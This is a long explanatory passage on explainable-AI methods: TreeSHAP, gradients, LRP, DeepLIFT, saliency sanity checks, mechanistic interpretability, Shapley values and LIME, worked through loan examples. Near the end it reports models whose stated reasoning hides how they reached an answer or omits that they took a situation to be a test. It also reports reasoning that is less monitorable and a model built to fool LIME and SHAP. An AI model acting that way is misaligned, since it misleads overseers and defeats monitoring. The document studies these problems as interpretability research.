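| Applicant | Income first: credit for income | Income first: credit for debt | Debt first: credit for income | Debt first: credit for debt |
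|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, low debt | +0.05 | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.45 |
| Steady income, high debt | +0.05 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.45 |
| No steady income, low debt | −0.45 | 0 | −0.90 | +0.45 |
| No steady income, high debt | −0.45 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |

The linear regression gave an approved applicant local contributions of 0.05 for income and 0.45 for debt. In each tree, the feature at the root gets the same contribution as in the regression. The other feature gets its regression contribution plus another 0.05, the part of the output that the regression could not reproduce because it comes from both features together. For approved applicants, the trees therefore differ only in which feature receives this joint effect. For an applicant who fails both tests, they disagree completely, because the feature at the root gets all the credit.

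The credit becomes more uneven as a rule gains conditions. If a rule requires three independent conditions and half the applicants meet each one, the mean rises from 1/8 to 1/4, 1/2 and 1. From the root down, the conditions therefore get credits of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, although all three are equally necessary. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) calls this pattern a strong bias. In an extreme case from *Random forest interpretation* (2016), the first test leaves the mean at 0.5 and gets no credit, although the output depends on both features.

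The remedy in *Random forest interpretation* is to credit each step to all the features tested so far. This solves the extreme case but not the loan example. If the tree tests income first, the approved applicant now gets 0.05 for income alone and 0.50 for income and debt together. If it tests debt first, the applicant gets 0.45 for debt alone and 0.10 for the two together.

In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) also object that a feature's credit can fall when the model relies on it more. In their first model, a patient's risk score is 80 with both fever and cough and 0 otherwise. All four combinations are equally common and the tree tests fever first, so a patient with both symptoms gets 20 points of credit for fever and 40 for cough. The second model adds 10 points for any patient with a cough, and its tree tests cough first.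 Cough now matters more, but its credit for the same patient falls to 25 while fever's rises to 40. Cough's impurity importance also falls.

The drop comes entirely from cough's new position in the tree. If the second model still tested fever first, cough's credit would rise from 40 to 45.

### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

Lundberg and colleagues propose averaging over all orders of the features instead of using only the order in the tree. This requires a way to compute the tree's output when only some features are known. Their algorithm, path-dependent TreeSHAP, starts at the root and takes the branch that fits the input whenever a node tests a known feature. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. A feature's score is a Shapley value, the average change in this output when the feature becomes known, taken over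 all orders of revealing the features.

In the loan example, the output for an approved applicant is 0.45 with nothing known, 0.50 with only income known, 0.90 with only debt known and 1 with both known. Income adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.075. Debt's score is 0.475. Both trees give these scores, and each feature now gets half of the joint effect of 0.05. In the first fever model, each symptom gets 30 points. In the second, cough gets 35 and fever gets 30.

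Equal credit also matches most people's intuition, at least in a simple case. Lundberg and colleagues showed the first fever tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk. An equal split was the most popular answer. A smaller group gave more to fever, the feature at the root, and the fewest gave more to cough, as Saabas's method does.

TreeSHAP is also fast because it keeps track of all the sets of known features in a single pass through the tree. Going through the sets one by one would double the work with each added feature. For a model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 features, TreeSHAP can explain a prediction in 0.08 seconds.

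The two loan trees get the same scores only because income and debt are independent. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom and colleagues use correlated features for their example of the square. They assume that 27% of the data lies in the top left, where the output is 1, and 39% in the top right, where it is 2. The bottom half, where it is 2.03, holds 33% on the left and 1% on the right. For a point in the top left, their formulas give these scores:

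| Scoring rule | Horizontal feature | Vertical feature |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, tree that tests the vertical feature first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| TreeSHAP, tree that tests the horizontal feature first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Shapley values that depend only on the function | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The reason is clearest when the algorithm's only information is that the point is on the left. In the tree that tests the vertical feature first, the algorithm must follow both branches at the root and weight them by the overall proportions, 34% bottom and 66% top, which gives 0.34 × 2.03 + 0.66 × 1 = 1.35. In the other tree, it goes left first and then uses the proportions among the points on the left, 55% bottom and 45% top, which gives 1.57. The two trees therefore give different average outputs for the same partial information, and more training data would not bring them closer.

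Filom and colleagues treat both trees as relevant, even though training would pick only the better one. The variance that remains after the first split is about 0.160 in one tree and 0.158 in the other, so a slightly different sample could reverse the choice.

The newer interventional version of TreeSHAP avoids the problem. It fills in unknown features with values from a set of background examples and runs the tree on the result, so its scores depend only on the function the tree computes and those examples. Filom and colleagues note that it has become the default in the SHAP software but slows down as the background set grows.

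### Should the order of the tests affect the explanation?

Permutation importance satisfies implementation invariance, but tree paths, impurity importance, Saabas's method and path-dependent TreeSHAP do not. One could defend all four as descriptions of the tree's structure.

That defence works well for the path. The income-first tree refuses applicants without a steady income and never tests their debt. The order of the tests sometimes matters to the person. If a clinic gives a second blood test only to patients with an abnormal first result, the order determines who has the second test, so an explanation should include it. The defence also works to some extent for Saabas's method, whose credits record how the average output changes after each test.

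It does not work for path-dependent TreeSHAP, which averages over all orders, including those the tree never uses, so its scores do not describe what the tree does with an input. Lundberg and colleagues intended the scores to be based on the expected output given the known features. That quantity depends on the function and the data, which are the same for the two trees in the square, so at least one tree's scores are wrong by that standard.

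The order of the tests in a forest is partly random, and nobody reads it across hundreds of trees. The order is even less useful for comparing model classes. A neural network that computes the loan rule has no root, so nothing in it could correspond to the difference between the two loan trees.

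## Neural networks: gradients, relevance scores and internal mechanisms

A neural network has no decision path to read, and in a network with several layers, the weights reveal little about any single feature. Most explanations therefore score the input features for one prediction, using either the slope of the output or a score passed back through the layers. Some researchers instead try to work out what the parts inside the network compute. People can also ask a language model, a network trained to predict text, for its reasons.

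### Gradients

The gradient consists of the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

score of x_i = ∂f/∂x_i

The partial derivative with respect to x_i is how fast the output changes when x_i changes slightly and the other features stay the same. In a linear regression, it equals the coefficient of x_i for every input. In a ReLU network, it is the slope of the linear piece that contains the input, so it can differ between two applicants. Software computes the derivatives for all features in one backward pass through the network, so the method takes little compute even for an image with a million pixels. A saliency map is a heatmap of their absolute values.

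In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) trained a ReLU network on simulated data with the target X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise. The gradient scores for X₁, X₂ and X₄ were close to 1 whatever the features' values. These scores correctly measure sensitivity, but they don't show how much X₂ contributed to a particular prediction.

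Multiplying the slope by the feature's value gives *gradient times input*, x_i × ∂f/∂x_i. In a linear model, this is the term w_i x_i. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. An extra euro in the second investment adds almost ten times as much as an extra euro in the first. But if the person puts 50,000 euros into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 52,500 euros of the final capital and the second for 10,000.

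Gradients of large networks are noisy because neighbouring facets can have very different slopes. *SmoothGrad* averages the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added:

score = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + noise_k)

where ∇f is the list of slopes. The result is usually a cleaner heatmap, but it still measures sensitivity.

### Saturation and baselines

A feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero, a problem called *saturation*. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though x is the only reason the output is 1. If x were income as a multiple of what the lender requires, an applicant with twice the required income would get a score of zero for income. SmoothGrad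 helps only if the noise it adds to x is wide enough to reach the sloping part.

A decision tree's output is flat between its jumps, so it is saturated almost everywhere and gradients are useless for explaining it.

The usual remedy is to compare the input with a baseline x̄, a reference input such as all zeros, a black image or the average of the data. *Occlusion* replaces one feature with its baseline value and records the change:

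score of x_i = f(x) − f(x with x_i set to x̄_i)

With a baseline of 0, occlusion gives the saturated feature a score of 1 − 0 = 1. The original version of occlusion moved a grey patch across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Ancona and colleagues show that the size of the patch strongly affects the result. Occlusion is also slow, because it runs the network again for every feature or patch.

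*Integrated gradients* moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

score of x_i = (x_i − x̄_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

In the saturation example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, which multiplied by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x̄), a property called completeness. Koenen and Wright state this for models that are differentiable almost everywhere, but the model must also be continuous. A tree is differentiable almost everywhere, but its output changes only in jumps, which the integral misses.

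The baseline also determines what the scores mean. In Koenen and Wright's simulated data, X₂ has a mean of 2, so its average score is about 2 when the baseline is zero and about 0 when the baseline is the mean. In an image, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the network recognises the object by its black parts.

### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share in the same way until it reaches the input. In its common ε version, neuron i receives

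r_i = Σ_j r_j × w_ji x_i / (Σ_k w_jk x_k + b_j ± ε)

Here r_j is the relevance of neuron j in the layer above, b_j is its intercept, x_i is the output of neuron i, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The rule divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons below in proportion to what each contributed to its input. Ancona and colleagues proved that, with ReLU neurons, the result equals gradient times input. They also found that the rule fails with activation functions that do not pass through zero, such as the sigmoid. With these functions, a neuron whose total input is near zero still has a sizeable output, so the ratio of output to input becomes huge and a few features get nearly all the relevance.

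DeepLIFT works in the same way but divides up differences from a baseline. It first runs the network on the baseline and records the output x̄_i of every neuron. It then starts from f(x) − f(x̄) and uses the rule

r_i = Σ_j r_j × w_ji(x_i − x̄_i) / Σ_k w_jk(x_k − x̄_k)

This also deals with saturation, because a neuron that is flat at the input can still differ from its baseline value.

### The approved applicant

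For an approved applicant, both features are 1. The smooth function x₁x₂ has the gradient (x₂, x₁), which is (1, 1) at this point. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion also gives (1, 1). On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient at (α, α) is (α, α), which averages to 0.5 for each feature, so integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5).

For the other two versions of the loan rule, the ReLU neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the tree with thresholds at 0.5, the scores for income and debt can differ:

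| Method | Product x₁x₂ | ReLU neuron | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Occlusion to zero | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients from zero | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| LRP | not applicable | (1, 1) | not applicable |
| DeepLIFT from zero | not applicable | (0.5, 0.5) | not applicable |

Of these methods, only occlusion gives the same result for all three, because it evaluates them only at points where they agree.

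The occlusion scores of (1, 1) add up to 2, although the output is only 1. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) treats attribution as dividing a difference in output among the features, and assigns a joint term such as x₁x₂ only to the features in it. On that view, occlusion counts the term twice. But occlusion tests something different, whether the applicant would still be approved if one feature were removed, and it correctly shows that removing either feature would end the approval.

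A baseline of zero is a poor choice for refused applicants. The product is 0 both for them and at the baseline, so occlusion and integrated gradients give only zeros. An approved applicant, (1, 1), is a more useful baseline. With it, both methods give −1 for income and 0 for debt when someone has low debt but no steady income. For someone who fails both tests, integrated gradients gives −0.5 to each feature, so it shows both problems, whereas neither tree's path did. Occlusion gives (0, 0) because fixing either problem alone would not change the decision.

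DeepLIFT can also depend on how a network is built. For inputs that are never negative, the networks

max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂)

always have the same output. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, because it uses only the slopes of the overall function. DeepLIFT therefore violates implementation invariance, as path-dependent TreeSHAP does for trees.

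### The 2018 sanity checks

By 2018, researchers often judged saliency maps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an edge detector, which does not use the model, produces images that look much like saliency maps. They proposed two tests. One compares the map from a trained network with the map from an untrained network that has the same architecture and random weights. The other compares the map from a network trained on the real labels with the map from one trained on shuffled labels. If the two maps in a test hardly differ, the method cannot be explaining what the network learned.

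The best-known method to fail was guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that also discards negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, failed both tests. The experiments used three types of network, trained on photographs, clothing images and handwritten digits. Deng and colleagues cite a theoretical result that helps explain the failures, which is that guided backpropagation essentially reconstructs part of the input image regardless of the network's decision.

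Later work showed that the result depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) combined several objects in one image and let only one determine the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object for the trained network but not for the random one, so both passed the sanity check. In an ordinary photograph with one prominent object, even a random network may produce a map that outlines that object. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that failing the check does not prove that a method generally ignores the weights. It may only show that, for this task, the network's architecture alone can produce something that looks like an explanation.

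Passing the randomisation test is not strong evidence either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) reports that maps made of random noise easily get high scores, because two noisy maps look different. A map can also score well by changing when the randomised weights barely affect the output. The test is still useful for catching a method that produces the same map whatever the network has learned. Regression coefficients pass almost by definition, since they are the weights being randomised.

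### Circuits and internal features

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the computation inside a network. Its basic unit is the *circuit*, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers also look for *internal features*, properties of the input that some part of the network represents. For example, a network that recognises rectangles might have neurons that detect edges, others that combine edges into right angles, and a final neuron that detects four right angles.

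A single neuron often seems to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by sharing neurons among them. Researchers therefore train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the neurons' activity as a longer list of internal features, only a few of which are active at once.

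In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used learned features to trace circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered Austin. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap because the researchers changed the supposed intermediate step and got the predicted result.

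A linear regression has no circuit to find beyond the formula itself, because each product w_i x_i goes straight into the sum. A tree comes closer, since the path an input takes is the part of the tree that produces the output, and each node stands for a condition such as "steady income and low debt". But these conditions refer directly to the inputs, so nobody has to discover what they mean. Unlike a network, a tree also cannot compute an intermediate result once and reuse it elsewhere, so it has to repeat the tests in every branch that needs them.

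### Is there only one mechanistic explanation?

Two decision trees for loan applications can compute the same rule through different paths, but each tree has only one path per applicant. A neural network's weights are just as definite, but many descriptions of the algorithm may fit them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search the possible explanations systematically.

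Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a network of its own and kept the 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with its activity and with the gates before it. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

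One reason there are so many is that a neuron's activity has to be divided into "0" and "1", and the dividing line can often go in more than one place. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activity is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible pairs. The neuron is an OR gate if the line is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if it is between 1 and 2.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to the neurons that might carry it out. They tried two of the 56 ways to write XOR with gates that a network of this depth could implement. For each, they looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

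As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers could not search the earlier layers, but the full set of earlier layers is a valid circuit, so the whole network must have at least that many.

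The totals probably overstate the number of real alternatives. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in a different group of neurons as a separate explanation, and many circuits may differ only by a connection that hardly matters. But OR and AND are different accounts of what a neuron does, and the standard tests ruled out neither kind of ambiguity. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may be acceptable for predicting or controlling the network. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses. Nobody has shown whether large language models have the same problem, because searching all their circuits is impossible.

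### Mechanistic research in late 2026

Researchers disagree about the right units for these explanations. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who helped find the early evidence for superposition, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread it. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that ordinary architectural improvements to an old image network made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, without changing its size or training data. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting strong positive and negative activity separately, but acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as one job.

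A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more direct measurements on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. This was a fairly easy test because the comparison was with random text.

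If individual neurons are interpretable, researchers do not have to choose among learned sets of internal features, which removes one source of conflicting explanations. But Méloux and colleagues used neurons as their units and still found thousands of explanations, so interpretable neurons would not be enough to identify a single algorithm.

Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.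 Lindsey writes that a complete account has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, although they are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these translation tools, the natural language autoencoder. It uses two copies of the language model. One turns a list of internal activations into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. Training does not directly reward truth or readability, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

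The newer tools still use the older gradient methods. The Jacobian lens, for example, averages gradients to read out the concepts that a language model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that uses LRP for the backward pass.

### A model's own stated reasons

A language model that rejects a loan application can also give a reason, such as that the applicant's debt was too high. This reason is easier to read than any attribution, but unlike a coefficient, it isn't built into the model. The model generates both the decision and the reason as text, and nothing guarantees that the same computation produced both.

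In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found clear mismatches between how Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its answers and how it computed them. When the model added two numbers, one set of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. In another test, the researchers gave it a hard problem with an incorrect hint. Its written solution looked like an ordinary calculation, but the circuit showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find steps that led to it.

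Most of the 2026 evidence is about reasons that models leave out of their output. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, their tool's descriptions sometimes indicated that the model took the situation to be a test, although its output never mentioned this. Anthropic has also reported an internal "workspace" in Claude that holds intermediate thoughts missing from the output.

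Newer models may be harder to check by reading what they write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model's stated reason can therefore be true but leave out what determined its decision.

A lender can partly test a stated reason without looking inside the model. If the stated reason for a refusal is high debt, the lender can lower the debt in the application, change nothing else and rerun the model. If the decision stays the same, high debt alone does not explain the refusal. The applicant may have had a second problem, as in the loan rule, or the debt may have had nothing to do with the decision.

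## Explaining every model the same way: Shapley values and the choice of comparison

A coefficient, a path through a tree and a gradient have different units and forms, so nobody can compare them directly. Some methods instead run the model on altered versions of the input and compute scores from the outputs alone, so the same procedure works for a regression, a tree or a neural network. The best-known examples are LIME and the SHAP family.

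The analyst still has to choose what the altered inputs look like. For the loan rule, that choice changes the scores far more than replacing the tree with a regression does.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. In a model, the features are the players and the output is the payoff. The calculation needs a value function v(S), which says what the model outputs when only the features in the set S are known. With d features, feature j receives

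φ_j = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The bracket is the change in output when j becomes known after the features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before j in a random order, so φ_j is the average change over all orders.

Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

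- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the output with everything known minus the output with nothing known.
- *Symmetry*: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- *Dummy*: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- *Linearity*: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, starts with games whose value is 1 if every member of a certain group is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives players outside the group nothing, and efficiency and symmetry together mean that the members share the 1 equally. Any value function that assigns 0 to the empty set is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the shares in every other game.

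Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and argued that three properties are enough to single out Shapley values. These are efficiency, a score of zero for missing features, and consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every set. But these properties do not replace symmetry, because, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, a method that always reveals the features in one fixed order also satisfies all three. Suppose the model is the product x₁x₂x₃, and every feature equals 1 in the input being explained but is almost always 0 in the data. That method then gives nearly all the credit to whichever feature comes last.

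For a linear model, the Shapley value reduces to a familiar formula. Suppose the analyst averages each unknown feature over the dataset, independently of the known ones. When x_j becomes known, the term w_j × (mean of x_j) changes to w_j x_j and nothing else changes. The difference is the same in every order, so

φ_j = w_j(x_j − mean of x_j)

which is the local contribution from the regression example.

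### The approved applicant

For an applicant with a steady income and low debt, path-dependent TreeSHAP gave Shapley values of 0.075 for income and 0.475 for debt. Averaging the unknown features over all applicants gives the same scores, because income and debt are independent.

If the analyst sets unknown features to 0 instead, the output stays at 0 until both features are known, so each gets a score of 0.5. Changing only the baseline, with the same model, applicant and formula, makes the difference between equal scores and a ratio above six to one.

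The first pair of scores is also an average over baselines. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a version of the Shapley value that compares the input with one baseline at a time and averages the results. For the approved applicant, this gives:

| Baseline applicant | Share of applicants | Score for income | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, low debt | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Steady income, high debt | 45% | 0 | 1 |
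| No steady income, low debt | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| No steady income, high debt | 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average | | 0.075 | 0.475 |

The rule treats the two features identically, but debt scores higher because most applicants who differ from the approved one differ only in their debt. Sundararajan and Najmi count unequal scores in such cases as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, find them reasonable, since a value far from its average does more to explain why the output is far from its average. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who sees only the scores could easily conclude that the rule gives more weight to debt.

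A well-chosen baseline can make an explanation more useful. For a refused applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline with the same age and any other features the applicant cannot change. Those features then score zero, so the explanation includes only features the applicant could change.

For an applicant who fails both tests, averaging over all baselines gives each feature a score of −0.225, so both failures show up in the explanation. Because the calculation uses only the outputs for the four real kinds of applicant, the product, the ReLU neuron and the tree get the same scores, whereas integrated gradients gave the tree only zeros.

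With continuous features and a fixed baseline, the four axioms no longer determine a single method, because Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy them. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³ at the point (5, 1), with a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, splitting the credit 5 to 1 in proportion to the inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi show that choosing between the methods takes further axioms. They find the proportional split slightly more principled in this example but do not claim that one method is better in general.

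### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a small linear model around it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first describe the input as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. They then make many copies with random parts removed, run the model on each copy, and choose the linear model g that minimises

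Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z is a copy, D is its distance from the original x, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Copies closer to the original get more weight. A limit on the number of parts in g keeps the explanation short.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

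The LIME paper also describes two limits of the method. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, no list of present or absent image patches can explain why. LIME's linear fit may also be poor if the model curves sharply near the input.

For the loan rule, the scores depend on how wide the neighbourhood is. Suppose removing a feature means setting it to 0, the four possible copies are equally common, and each removal multiplies a copy's weight by a. The best linear fit then gives both features a score of 1/(1 + a). In a wide neighbourhood, where a is near 1, the scores are near 0.5, like the Shapley values from a baseline of zero, and the fitted model predicts only about 0.75 for an applicant whose actual output is 1. As the neighbourhood narrows and a approaches 0, the scores approach 1, like the gradient of the product.

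Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make this kind of regression return Shapley values. For a set of k known features out of d, the weight is

(d − 1) / (C(d, k) × k × (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of sets of size k. The resulting method is KernelSHAP. With four features, sets of one or three get a weight of 0.25 and sets of two get 0.125. The weight is infinite when no feature or every feature is known, so the fit must be exact in those two cases. LIME's weights, by contrast, keep falling as more of the input is removed.

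For the approved applicant, the fitted model must start at the mean output of 0.45 and end at 1, so the scores must add up to 0.55. Income on its own adds 0.05 and debt on its own adds 0.45, which leaves 0.05 unexplained. Least squares splits this equally between them, which again gives 0.075 for income and 0.475 for debt.

An exact calculation needs the value of all 2^d sets of features, which is generally infeasible above about 20 features. In practice, KernelSHAP therefore samples the sets, which adds random error. KernelSHAP also lets the analyst choose the value function, so two analysts can both use it correctly and get different scores.

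### Two meanings of "unknown"

When features are correlated, there are two common ways to define the output with only some of them known. The *conditional* value function averages the output over people who share the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The *interventional* value function keeps the known values fixed and fills in the rest from the whole population, whether or not the combination is realistic:

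v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because that version is hard to compute, they assumed that the features are independent and approximated it with the interventional version. When features are correlated, the two versions are different quantities.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with two features that are always equal, only one of which the model uses. In a lending version, half of the applicants have both a steady income and a permanent contract, and the other half have neither. The model outputs 1 for a steady income and ignores the contract. For an applicant with both:

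| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Output with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with only income known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only the contract known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Score for income | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Score for the contract | 0.25 | 0 |

Under the conditional version, the contract gets half the credit because it reveals the applicant's income, even though the model never uses it.

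Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake about causation. They separate an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Income and contracts may influence each other in the world, but inside the program each input is just a cause of the output. The right way to find one input's effect is therefore to set it and leave the others as they usually are, as the interventional version does. This requires no causal knowledge about the world, but it also means that the scores describe only the program, not what would happen if the applicant actually got a new job.

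They support the argument with experiments on linear models, in which the interventional scores come closer to w_j(x_j − mean of x_j) than the conditional ones do. But they define the correct answer in advance as that formula, which is exactly the interventional Shapley value of a linear model. The experiments therefore measure how well the software estimates the scores and cannot show which definition is right.

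Conditional Shapley values can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model f ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that this does not violate the axioms, because the axioms apply to the value function v, and the conditional version of v can depend on such a feature. In their example, a linear model predicts the progression of diabetes from three of ten measurements, yet the conditional scores of the other seven are not zero.

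They found a more practical problem when they estimated the conditional version directly from the training data. If no two patients share a value for any measurement, any single measurement identifies the patient. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so all features get the same average score, whatever the model does. Treating similar values as equal avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

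The interventional version has a different weakness, which is that it can run the model on impossible inputs, such as the applicant in the contract example with a permanent contract and no steady income. The model's output for such inputs may be meaningless because nothing in training constrained it. The output can also be designed to mislead. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built a model that discriminated against real people but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so the explanations showed no discrimination.

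### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the purpose. Interventional scores are true to the model because only features it uses get credit, while conditional scores are true to the data because correlated features share credit.

One of their examples is the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, explained at the point (1, 1, 1) when each feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the features are independent, the interventional and conditional scores are both 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, the interventional scores stay the same, but the conditional scores become 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

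An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the interventional version. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lending platform LendingClub to predict default. They then ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set the top features to their averages one by one, and recorded how the predicted log-odds of default fell. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment.) The log-odds fell much faster when they used the interventional ranking.

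This result was close to guaranteed. In a logistic regression, setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly that feature's interventional score, so ranking features by this score always puts the most effective change first. The experiment does confirm that applicants can use interventional scores to see how the model would respond to a different entry. It does not show that they could make the change in real life, or change one feature without affecting others.

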